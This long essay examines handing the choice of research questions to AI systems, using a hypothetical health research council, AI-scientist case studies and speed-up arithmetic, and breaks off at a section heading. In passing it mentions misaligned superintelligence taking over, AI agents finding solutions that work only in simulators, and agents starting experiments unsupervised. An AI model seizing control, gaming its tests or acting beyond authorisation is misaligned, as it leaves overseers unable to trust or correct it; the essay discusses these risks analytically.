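# Delegating the direction of science to superintelligent AI: dependence, concentrated knowledge and the loss of independent research capacity

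## How research questions are chosen, and what handing over the choice means

Directing research means deciding which questions scientists study, what resources they get, when they stop, and what the findings are for. Researchers, funders, governments and firms make these decisions today, and AI systems have begun to do part of the work. If AI comes to do research better than people can, an organisation or country could let an AI system decide what to study, and buy the results much as it buys electricity.

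Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including research. It does not yet exist across all of science, but there are already AI scientists, systems that propose hypotheses, plan and run studies, and interpret the results with little human guidance. They usually run on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. The maker typically keeps the model on its own computers and rents out access. Some makers instead publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker.

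Science as a service means buying research on demand from an outside supplier instead of keeping the people and equipment to do it. When AI does the research, the supplier is the company or state that owns and runs the AI system. An organisation or nation has independent research capacity if it can choose, carry out, check and apply research without relying on a particular supplier. Much of the argument over delegation is about what happens to that capacity.

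### Who sets research direction now

Several groups share the choice of research questions. Legislatures and ministries set total funding and broad priorities, such as how much goes to cancer research and how much to particle physics. Funding agencies turn those priorities into calls for proposals, and panels of scientists rank the proposals. Researchers decide what to propose and, once they have a grant, what to try each week and when to give up. Firms, which pay for more than half of research and development across the rich countries, mostly study what they expect to sell.

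Countries divide these powers differently. Under Britain's Haldane principle, which Parliament wrote into law in 2017, expert reviewers choose between individual proposals and ministers set the overall budget. In the United States, Congress votes separate sums for most of the National Institutes of Health, and outside scientists then score each application. DARPA, the American defence research agency, gives individual programme managers wide freedom to pick projects. Governments have also started to build AI into their research systems, as in the US Genesis Mission.

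The arrangement is slow, and scientists often complain about it. But it spreads the choice over many people who know and want different things, and a proposal that one funder rejects can go to another.

### Planned science and self-coordinating science

People have long disagreed about whether anyone should direct science from above. J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, argued for it in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He estimated that Britain spent about a tenth of one percent of its national income on research, and he thought it spent even that wastefully, with laboratories duplicating one another's work while industry and the military took the useful results. He wanted far more money and a flexible plan that started from human needs such as food and health and left room for basic research. He pointed to the Soviet Union as evidence that a state could organise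 science on this scale.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who later turned to philosophy, helped found the Society for Freedom in Science in 1940 to oppose this programme. He gave his fullest reply in the 1962 essay "The Republic of Science". As Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* summarises it, scientists form a self-governing community whose members make independent judgements, and those judgements coordinate the community's work much as prices coordinate a market. Each published discovery changes what other scientists find worth doing next.

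Polanyi explained the mechanism by imagining many helpers who must finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Giving each a share of the pieces to work on alone would achieve almost nothing, because few of the pieces would fit together. Putting one person in charge, with everyone else waiting for orders, would slow the group to that person's pace. The helpers do best if they all work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can see when a piece goes in and look for the next step it makes possible. Polanyi argued that a scientific planner is in the position of the person in charge. No one understands more than a small part of science well enough to say what should come next, and the practical uses of a discovery are often impossible to foresee. Polanyi recalled that when he and Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, a few months before the atomic bomb,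 neither could name a technical use for the theory of relativity.

Polanyi's main argument is that no planner can know enough to direct science, and a superintelligent AI might not have that limit. If it had read every paper and could follow every field, it might see how all the work fits together, and a central planner of the kind Bernal wanted would no longer seem impossible.

Two difficulties remain. Part of what scientists know is what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, skill and judgement that people pass on through practice and that nobody can fully write down. An AI system that learns mainly from text may miss some of it, though a system that ran thousands of its own experiments could presumably acquire a good deal. The harder problem is who sets the purposes of research. Cosmos Institute draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Karl Popper, who imagined an "induction machine"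 that discovers laws by itself. Popper argued that its builders must first give it some standard of what counts as relevant or interesting. Somebody therefore still chooses what the research is for, and that may be a supplier whom neither scientists nor voters appointed. Bernal would have had as much reason to object to this as Polanyi, because a private supplier, rather than the public, would be doing the planning.

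### Five levels of delegation

How much an organisation gives up depends on which decisions it hands over. A hypothetical national health research council employs 1,000 researchers in its own institutes on a fixed yearly budget, and its board answers to the health minister. One of its programmes studies infections that patients catch in hospital. A supplier offers the council an AI scientist, which it can use at any of five levels of delegation.

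| Level | What the AI system does | Example at the council |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carrying out a study | Runs a study that people have designed | Analyses ten years of ward records according to the team's own statistical plan |
| 2. Choosing the method | Decides how to answer a question that people have set | Chooses between a records study and a clinical trial to find out whether copper bed rails reduce infections |
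| 3. Proposing hypotheses | Suggests what might be true and worth testing | Suggests that a common stomach medicine makes patients more prone to infection |
| 4. Choosing projects | Decides which studies get staff and money, and when they stop | Funds 12 of 90 candidate studies and closes three that are already running |
| 5. Setting the agenda and budget | Decides which fields the organisation works in and how much each receives | Moves a fifth of the council's money from hospital infections to dementia |

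Mistakes become harder to see further down the table. A council statistician can rerun a faulty analysis of the ward records and get a different number, but nothing in the council's files would show that the system had failed to suggest the stomach medicine. Choosing projects also has lasting effects, because staff move to the funded work and the skills needed for other work fade. The move from hospital infections to dementia is only partly a scientific matter, because it depends on how much one patient's suffering should count against another's, which greater skill in biology does not settle.

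The levels describe who decides in practice, whatever the formal rules are. If the board keeps the right to approve every project but signs the system's list unchanged year after year because no member feels able to dispute it, the council has delegated the choice of projects. An organisation also doesn't have to move through the levels in order. The council could let an AI system pick its projects while its own staff did all the laboratory work, which might even be the easier arrangement where robots are less dexterous than people.

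The abilities the council keeps matter as much as the level it chooses. Its 1,000 researchers give it absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere, which organisations build largely by doing research themselves. They also let it act as an intelligent customer, a buyer with enough expertise to specify, supervise and judge the work it contracts out. If the council contracted out all its research and kept only 20 contract managers, it would have the same budget and title but might well lose both abilities.

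A verified finding is a claim that someone has confirmed by accepted methods, whether or not anyone can explain it. An understood finding is a verified finding that people can also explain, defend and contest. If the supplier's system designs a drug that clears infections in a proper trial, but no one can say how the drug works, the council has a verified finding that it does not understand.

### From rented robots to rented hypotheses

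People bought research long before AI, but the phrase "science as a service" became a product name with laboratories that customers operate over the internet. Campus Technology's *Transcriptic Launches Science-as-a-Service Platform* reported on an early one in 2014. Transcriptic, founded in 2012, let biologists write an experimental protocol as machine-readable instructions, send it to an automated laboratory and follow the run remotely. The customer chose the experiment and robots carried it out. Justin Siegel, a chemist at the University of California, Davis, whose centre used the service, said that it freed students for the creative parts of research, such as design. In terms of the council, the customer delegated only carrying out the study.

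By 2022 such "cloud labs" had become a small industry. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes how Emerald Cloud Lab in San Francisco sold capacity much as an internet provider sells bandwidth. An academic customer paid about $24,000 a month to run three processes at once, and the largest subscriptions cost more than $1 million a year. Technicians still did the steps that robots could not. Ireland also reported that machine learning was increasingly driving "the direction and scope of the experimentation itself", and that the cloud lab company Strateos was attracting large companies from outside science, which had questions but no laboratory skills. Such companies have no laboratory of their own to use if they lose access to the service.

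Lila, an American company, now sells scientific reasoning as well as laboratory work. (Its trademark for the product, Scientific Superintelligence, should not be confused with superintelligence as defined above.) Customers can have their own scientists use Lila's scientific reasoning model or get help from Lila's scientists. They can add access to what Lila calls AI Science Factories, automated laboratories that the AI uses to go from hypothesis to experiment. On its sales page, Lila offers all this on demand, with nothing for the customer to build, and promises that partners keep control of their research processes and data. It also advertises a proprietary "learning loop" that improves with every experiment. These are a seller's claims about its own product, but they show that hypotheses and tests are now offered as one package. Transcriptic's customers had to have an experiment in mind,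 whereas a customer of Lila could start with little more than a goal.

Some years earlier, Eric Drexler, an engineer and futurist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had described where this development could ultimately lead. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that superintelligence would more likely arrive as a growing collection of services that perform tasks for people, including the development of new services, than as the single mind with its own aims that people usually pictured. Research would then be something that people order. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Speed may force a trading firm or an air-defence unit to let machines decide, whereas people who make large strategic choices usually have time to take advice and weigh it. If the same holds for the council, AI will carry out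 studies and propose hypotheses while the board goes on setting the agenda. That prediction is reasonable as long as the board can tell good advice from bad, but much less so if the board has lost the expertise to do so, or sees a rival council follow its AI's advice and get better results.

### How far delegation has gone

Kosmos, an AI scientist from the company Edison Scientific, is an example of what a single system can take over. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset. Kosmos then works in cycles, launching up to ten tasks in each. Some tasks go to an agent that writes code to analyse the data, and others go to an agent that searches and reads the literature. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a "world model", a structured record that all the agents share, and uses it to propose the next cycle's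 tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code. Once it rates the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

In one test, Kosmos had to find which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. The dataset held chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice, mice kept warm, and untreated mice. Kosmos settled on the recycling of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The team that collected the data had reached the same conclusion in work that was still unpublished, and nine of the 15 metabolites that Kosmos ranked highest were also on the team's list. Kosmos then tried to rule out a competing explanation, that the mice were making nucleotides from scratch, but could not do so because the data recorded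 amounts at one moment, not rates over time.

The scientist chooses the project by choosing the objective and the data. Within a run, Kosmos chooses methods, proposes hypotheses and carries out the analysis. Expert evaluators checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4 percent of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 percent for statements from data analysis and 82.1 percent for those from the literature, but only 57.9 percent for statements that interpreted the two together. This last figure matters most for delegating direction, because deciding what to study next depends on what the results mean when taken together.

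Google's Co-Scientist, which Juraj Gottweis and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, covers less of the research process. As Mitchener and colleagues note, it generates hypotheses but does not perform or analyse experiments. A scientist writes a research goal and any constraints in ordinary language. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, and another reviews them for soundness and novelty. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in simulated debates and keeps a running score, much as chess federations rate players. Other agents combine and revise the strongest hypotheses, and recurring criticisms feed into the next round. The scientist receives a ranked list with suggestions for testing.

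In the best-known trial, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain genetic elements, which can carry genes for virulence, come to be in many different species of bacteria. Its top-ranked answer, that the elements use tails from a range of viruses, matched what the team had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The hypothesis is impressive, but the team had supplied the question, and it had taken them years of work on the subject to recognise that it was a good one.

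Some AI systems already in use also generate the research questions. 光明日报's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's survey of working scientists, describes one that Zhu Chen, an economist at China Agricultural University, built from several AI agents. Over 14 runs it drew 79 candidate research questions from a local database, and 87 percent of them met three basic conditions: the variables existed, the design suited the data, and the statistical method was feasible. A study can meet all three conditions and still not be worth doing. Another economist, who had looked through most of the 200 or more AI-generated papers that a University of Zurich team has made public, told the newspaper that very few of the topics deserved further work. Xu Xun, a leading scientist at the Chinese genomics company BGI, holds that AI in the life sciences can complete a discovery but cannot pose an original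 question. This is one expert's judgement from September 2026, and similar judgements in this field have quickly become outdated.

R&D World quotes researchers who found five recurring failures in AI research agents: poor judgement about the bar for publishable research, uncreative responses to flaws in a study's design, trouble abandoning dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drift from instructions. At least three of these would matter a great deal to the council if it let such an agent pick its projects, since choosing projects is largely a matter of knowing what is worth doing, what resources it will take and when to stop.

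### What scientists ask AI to decide

The evidence on scientists' everyday use of AI comes mainly from companies that sell the tools. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with its model Claude. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is based on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. OpenAI's study is the most detailed on how scientists and AI divide the work on ideas.

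Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT under an OpenAI programme. Software sorted the messages by research activity, so the researchers saw the categories but not the text. In a separate survey, 251 participants estimated that the same work would take them nearly twice as long without AI. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Ideas made up a smaller share, but 68 percent of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, also titled *Science at the Frontier*.

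Scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a specific research question, they typically brought the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. According to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, scientists asked for research questions in about 23 percent of the messages about ideas, for improvements to an existing idea in 36 percent, and for help with a question they had already specified in 35 percent. The remaining 6 percent fitted none of these categories.

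People still supply the starting point most of the time, but they lean on AI for proposals while the topic is still open, the stage closest to setting the direction of research. How much this matters depends on what they do with the proposals. A scientist who asks for 20 ideas and rejects them all has not delegated the choice. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao told *Nature* nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

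Scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output after about one-third of requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise. 智东西 reports a rate of 38 percent for writing and 34 percent for research software. Scientists may also have checked output from the other two-thirds of requests, since they can test code on a laptop, look up a reference or discard an answer without any record in the chat. In the survey, 45 percent named the time they spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most common problem.

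All three authors have ties to OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) points out that the company sells access to ChatGPT. OpenAI was studying its own users, who had volunteered. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains that the company drew the first large group of participants by lottery, but only from eligible researchers who had applied. 许 also relays the criticism that no person checked how the software sorted the messages. The study is good evidence of how scientists who are willing to use a chatbot divide the work with it. It provides little evidence about scientists who avoid AI, and none about institutions, because no funder or laboratory director was making decisions in these chats.

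On this evidence, present systems are well into the first three levels. AI carries out studies, chooses methods and proposes hypotheses, while people set the objective and check much of the output. Public examples of an organisation that lets AI choose its projects or set its budget are hard to find, but there is pressure in that direction. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If the council's AI system produces 900 plausible ideas about hospital infections in a week and the laboratories can test 40 in a year, someone has to choose which 40 to test, and the obvious tool for that is another AI system.

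Present AI systems and their users can already provide evidence on some effects of delegation: whether AI narrows the range of research questions, whether people who rely on it lose skill, how well they catch its errors, and what happens when a supplier changes its terms or withdraws access. Older cases of outsourcing offer evidence on whether a buyer can judge work that it no longer knows how to do. Some claims about delegation assume superintelligence: that an AI system would choose projects better than any panel in every field, that its correct results would routinely be beyond the understanding of every living expert, or that the owner of one system could come to know far more than the rest of the world's scientists combined. Evidence from 2026 can make these claims more or less plausible, but no one has yet been able to test them.

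## What organisations and nations would gain

### The cost of delay

Suppose that a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and that delegating the research to AI would bring it to patients three years sooner. Delegation would then prevent about 300,000 deaths. If the health research council refuses to delegate because it wants to protect its researchers' skills, it has to count those deaths as an opportunity cost, the value of what it gives up by its choice. These deaths are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients who died for lack of a treatment that did not yet exist.

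Many scientists think gains of this size are possible. In OpenAI's survey, as 许 reports, about half of the respondents expected AI to bring some discoveries three to six years sooner. Predictions of the total effect vary widely. *AI in Science*, an economics chapter by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), quotes two from 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The economist Daron Acemoglu thought it unlikely that AI would change science on a large scale within ten years. The chapter adds that heads of AI companies have a reason to be optimistic, since optimism helps them raise money.

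Even if the three years are real, not all of them depend on handing over research direction. The council could let AI read the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse trials while its board kept choosing the projects. If the board's review takes two weeks, dropping it would save about 3,800 lives, at 100,000 lives a year. That is still a great many people, and in a pandemic it might justify a temporary exception, but it is about an eightieth of the 300,000 lives for the full three years. The larger figure counts against the board only if the board would have picked the wrong project.

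### Why faster thinking speeds up research less than expected

AI can speed up some parts of a research project, such as reading, planning and analysis, far more than others, such as waiting for cells to grow. Let f be the share of the original work that AI accelerates, and s the factor by which it accelerates that share. Then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The parts of a project that AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a project takes ten years and AI can do eight years of the work 100 times faster, those eight years shrink to about a month, but the other two don't change. The project now takes 2.08 years, which is about 4.8 times faster. An infinitely fast AI system would make it only 5 times faster.

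| Share of work accelerated (f) | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 percent | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95 percent | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

The same reasoning applies to whole economies. Agrawal and his co-authors cite a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that output would rise by only 50 percent if AI took over all cognitive labour, about a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well. The formula gives the same result when f is one third.

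Drug development shows why the slow part is hard to shrink. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has doubled about every nine years. Clinical trials account for much of this, because volunteers are scarce and each new drug has to beat a longer list of existing ones. AI could make recruitment even harder, since treatments that suit narrower groups of patients leave fewer people eligible for each trial. Old medical records can't replace trials because they show correlations, not causes. Simulations help weed out bad ideas, but they are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that work only in a simulator.

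Still, a modest speed-up can be worth a lot. If testing takes six of the ten years needed to develop a drug, and AI does everything else 100 times faster, the whole process is only about 1.7 times faster, but the drug arrives almost four years sooner. The 300,000 lives in the example do not depend on a dramatic speed-up.

Google's September 2026 study allows a rough estimate of how much present systems speed up research. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time into more research. The average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). For someone who works 50 hours a week, the old workload would now take about 43 hours, a speed-up of about 1.16 times. Checking AI output may reduce this gain.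 Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for checking, and a quarter of them goes on it, the speed-up falls to about 1.12 times.

This could be consistent with the near doubling of speed in OpenAI's survey, though the two look very different. If AI makes some work go 1.9 times as fast, and that work fills 30 percent of the week, the formula gives an overall speedup of 1.17 times.

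The Google survey also suggests that the delay has moved to the laboratory. About 44 percent of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Both results would be expected if thinking got faster but testing did not. However, the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the answers are the scientists' own estimates. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, whom Xu quotes on OpenAI's similar survey, thinks people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

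Fields that need little laboratory work could gain much more. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of research sessions, gives scenarios for statistics and computer science in which output roughly doubles with present AI abilities and rises by up to 15 or 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. Anthropic's researchers say these figures follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

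The formula treats the amount of slow work as fixed, but choosing better experiments could reduce it. Suppose AI chose experiments for the ten-year project so well that one year of testing did the work of two. The total speed-up would rise from 4.8 to about 9.3. Once thinking is fast, most of the remaining gain comes from testing the right things, which is a stronger reason to delegate research direction than faster thinking is.

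### Whether people choose questions badly

There is good evidence that scientists collectively choose questions inefficiently. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (*PNAS*, 2015), Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues used millions of biomedical papers and patents published over 30 years to build a network of chemicals, linking any two that had a published relationship. Scientists mostly looked for new links close to molecules that were already important, and they became more cautious over time. The team then used a supercomputer to test thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The scientists' actual strategy worked well in the early exploration of a field and produced the steady output that careers depend on, but other strategies found new links much more efficiently in a mature field. Discovery would have gone faster if scientists had taken more risks and published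 their failures.

Research funding doesn't closely follow need. In *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (2011), Leslie Gillum and colleagues compared what the US National Institutes of Health spent on 29 common conditions with the years of healthy life Americans lost to each. This burden explained only about a third of the variation in funding. AIDS received far more than its burden would predict, while depression and chronic lung disease received far less.

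An AI system has no career to protect and no patients' lobby to please, so it might choose research directions better than people do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes one small case in which an AI system chose better than an expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates based on decades of experience and a review of the literature, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration. However, the comparison covered only five drugs in laboratory cells, and the account comes from the company that built Co-Scientist.

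If such results held up widely, the benefit would be large. Agrawal and his co-authors model research productivity as the product of four factors: how well a team generates questions, generates ideas, designs tests and carries them out. In this model, a team that becomes twice as productive at generating questions doubles its output, even if its tests go no faster.

The evidence of bad choices is a weaker case for delegation than it first seems. Rzhetsky and colleagues measured how fast a strategy found links, not how much the links mattered. Their remedies also don't need AI, because funders could already reward risk and publish failures. Present AI tools may even make scientists more cautious, since Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists who use them notice a tilt toward safer questions. There are also good reasons not to allocate money by disease burden alone. Some diseases offer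 better research opportunities than others, and Americans lose fewer years of life to AIDS than they once did partly because research on it succeeded. Where the mismatch between funding and burden is a mistake, comparing the two sets of figures would be enough to reveal it. Correcting it takes a government willing to move the money, and a government that ignores its own statistics could also ignore an AI system's advice.

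### Combinations that people overlook

AI might also find ideas that no person would have had. Discoveries often connect things that specialists in different fields know separately. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans trained a model on a network of scientists, materials and material properties, so it could estimate which connections some expert was in a position to notice. It was up to 400 percent better at predicting future discoveries than models that used only the content of papers. They also used the method to generate hypotheses that were scientifically plausible but far from anyone's expertise. They called these "alien" hypotheses, and expected that without help nobody would pursue them for a long time.

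That was a specialised model, but general AI systems can now do something similar in conversation with a scientist. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped pressing Anthropic's Claude to work on his own problems and let it look for problems that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations in quantitative science. Similar calculations arise in distant fields, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

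At first, however, many of these connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz had to bring in experts from each field, who steered the work toward questions their colleagues cared about. The main difficulty with neglected combinations is that there are vastly more of them than anyone could test, and people have ignored most of them for good reason. Agrawal and his co-authors, who regard search through combinations as AI's main contribution to science, still expect it to require human judgement for the next ten years or so, though they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire that judgement. If it does, the experts' steering will matter less than it did for Schwartz in 2026.

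### Research for places that have little

The gains might be greatest where there is least research now. A small country without a virology institute could order a study of a local virus that no foreign laboratory had chosen to study. Such a country would also risk less than the council, because it has few research skills to lose. Google DeepMind expects that agents could let small teams take on ambitious projects, which would particularly help smaller and poorer countries if the price is low enough. It also argues that a country's ability to use AI agents throughout its science may matter more than whether it can train its own frontier model.

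In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its frontier models for 100,000 researchers at selected academic institutions, along with training and expert support. It planned to admit 10,000 in the summer and the rest through 2027, and each approved researcher could invite up to four colleagues. Within two weeks it had received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 places. 智东西 reports that by November 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined and OpenAI had raised its target to more than 200,000. In the next round, the first 50,000 eligible applicants could each bring two collaborators.

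This programme is generous, but it was not designed for places with little research. At launch, it was open only to recognised, degree-granting colleges and universities with "a high level of research activity". More generally, Codreanu and colleagues found that the use of AI for science rises with the size of a country's scientific workforce. The small country with the local virus would need laboratories, patients for testing and people who could judge the answer, none of which come with access to a model. The programme also leaves research direction with the researchers, which OpenAI describes as its strategy, so it is better evidence for the value of AI as a tool than for the value of delegation. Even so, a country with no virologists might reasonably prefer an answer it can only partly check to no answer.

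### Falling behind

Some people who dislike delegation may accept it because others will do it anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times today's pace, a country that started two years late would be 20 years behind by present standards. It might buy its medicines and weapons from countries that had not waited, on terms those countries set.

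MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves treat this pressure as a danger. They describe a race in which the least careful actors get ahead and the careful ones lower their standards to keep up. People might also voluntarily hand over one function after another to AI systems that do it better, until little human control is left.

Competition can lead rivals to delegate even when this leaves them all worse off. Suppose that two rival councils each produce research worth 10 while people direct it. If only one delegates, it gets 12 and the other drops to 7, because funding and staff move to the leader. If both delegate, neither gains on the other and both lose expertise, so each gets 8. Each council therefore does better by delegating whatever its rival does, but both end up with less than they had at the start. If both would instead get 11 by delegating, both should delegate. The argument from competition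 can't settle which case is real, because that depends on the gains and losses from delegation, which people disagree about.

How far a country that abstains falls behind also depends on whether the leaders publish their results. It can use their discoveries only if they publish them and it still has the expertise to understand and apply them. A country would probably lose much less by refusing only to let AI set its research agenda than by refusing to use AI at all.

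### Problems to leave for later

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, and then criticise, an argument that effort spent on some problems now may be wasted if superintelligence is coming. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what people intend. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and progress on other problems will have been for nothing. If it is aligned, it can solve those problems for us. On this argument, alignment is therefore the only thing we need to work on today.

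They accept the argument for some kinds of research. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, then searching for drug candidates by hand matters only for the years until that happens. But they list several kinds of work that people should not put off:

- **Problems that arrive early.** People could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company. A later superintelligence could not easily undo this, since the same people would control it.
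- **Opportunities that close early.** Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and these may last. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate. It is also easier to agree on sharing power while nobody knows who will end up with it.
- **Work that changes the help itself.** People can act now to bring superintelligent help forward, to improve it, or to affect who has access to it.

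One of their reasons for starting early is that training people takes a long time, and this matters a great deal to the council. If people are still in charge after superintelligence arrives, they will have to make very important decisions using what they already know. There may be no time to learn the background. So the council could sensibly wind down its manual search for drugs but keep training people who understand infection.

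Even for drug research, it is hard to decide whether to wait for better AI, because nobody knows when it will come. Suppose that the council's own scientists would find the life-saving treatment in six years. If the council keeps searching, and AI arrives in two years and finds the treatment at once, the council will have wasted two years of salaries. If the council stops searching and the AI takes ten years, the treatment will come four years late, and 400,000 people will die whom it would have saved. The council should probably keep searching unless the money would do a great deal of good elsewhere.

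### AI scientists within reformed institutions

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) accept much of this case but still want people to direct research. They are mostly physicists and astronomers, and some of them built Denario, a system of AI agents that reads the literature, writes and runs code, and tests hypotheses. In one demonstration, Denario had to find the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of unphysical solutions, and did so on its own. They expect such systems to explore far more hypotheses than people could.

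They divide the work using the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which means whatever lies within reach of existing knowledge. They think that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers fall within it, and that AI is superb at exploring it. People would decide which possibilities matter, invent new ways to think about a subject, and take responsibility for where research goes. Under this division, the council would delegate work up to and including proposing hypotheses, but nothing beyond that.

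Jimenez and colleagues don't think today's institutions could manage even this much. Machines can already write plausible papers faster than referees can read them, and false results can end up in the next models' training data. If everyone uses the same few models, methods may converge, and people may stop acquiring expertise that AI seems to make unnecessary. Jimenez and colleagues also worry about dangerous biology and chemistry, agents that start physical experiments unsupervised, and AI that improves itself unsafely.

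They propose that papers come with a machine-readable record of what AI did, and with code that others can rerun. A person should have to authorise any physical experiment before an AI system starts it, and the laboratory should log the decision. Funders should pay for unfashionable methods and for replications that try to prove a result wrong. Much of this is still undeveloped. They say that nobody has worked out what effective authorisation would look like in a busy laboratory, and that few funders track the variety of methods they support.

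Their division of labour also rests on the claim that framing meaningful questions "remains deeply human". Schwartz's experience supports this claim for present systems, but a superintelligence would probably be better than people at framing questions too. People would then need another reason to keep the final say. Jimenez and colleagues suggest one when they make people responsible for the direction of knowledge. The council's board, unlike an AI system, can answer to a minister and the public for moving money away from hospital infections.

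## How the choice of questions passes to the system and its owner

### From a ranking to an agenda

The council could lose control of its research direction without deciding to give it up. Its laboratories can test only 40 of the 900 ideas about hospital infections in a year, and the AI system ranks the ideas by how likely each is to lead to a useful result. Six hundred of them concern medicines that patients take, on which the council has ten years of records. The other 300 concern ventilation, which hospitals have hardly measured. The staff reasonably start at the top of the list, where 38 of the first 40 ideas concern medicines, because the system can make confident predictions about some of the medicines but only vague ones about air flow.

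A year later the council has published 38 results about medicines and two about ventilation. Other scientists build on these results, and the papers become training data for the system's next version. The next ranking favours medicines even more, although nobody has found any evidence against ventilation. The system has less data on ventilation because the first ranking led few scientists to study it.

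This can happen even if every ranking is accurate on the evidence available at the time, and mistakes make it worse. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that once a flawed result enters the training data of the next generation of models, it shapes later hypotheses and experiments instead of remaining an isolated error. Jeannot offers no measurements of this, but developers do train models on published papers, so it could happen.

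Taking a rejected proposal to another funder helps much less if both funders use the same AI system, which will probably rank the ventilation study low both times.

### Approval without choice

The council's board may still approve every study that goes ahead. Suppose the system rejects 860 ideas, which no board member reads, and recommends 40. The board meets for six hours to consider the 40, which gives it nine minutes for each, and rejects ten. The system has then made nearly 99 percent of the rejections.

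The board's remaining power is also likely to shrink. Members have to give a reason to reject a recommended study but not to accept one. People will blame the board if it overrides the system and its own choice fails, but if it follows the system and the study fails, they will blame bad luck or the supplier. The pressure is stronger when the system has a good record, because its recommendations are harder to dispute. After some years the board may reject nothing, even though its formal powers have not changed.

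An outsider can't easily tell when this has happened, because a board that approves every proposal may really agree with every one. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that no one can observe whether a person "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They would require a named person to answer for each research question, endorse it for reasons that person can state, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposal. This rule is sensible, but the AI could also write the reasons, so a better test would be a meeting where board members had to defend their choices without its help.

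### Whether AI has narrowed science so far

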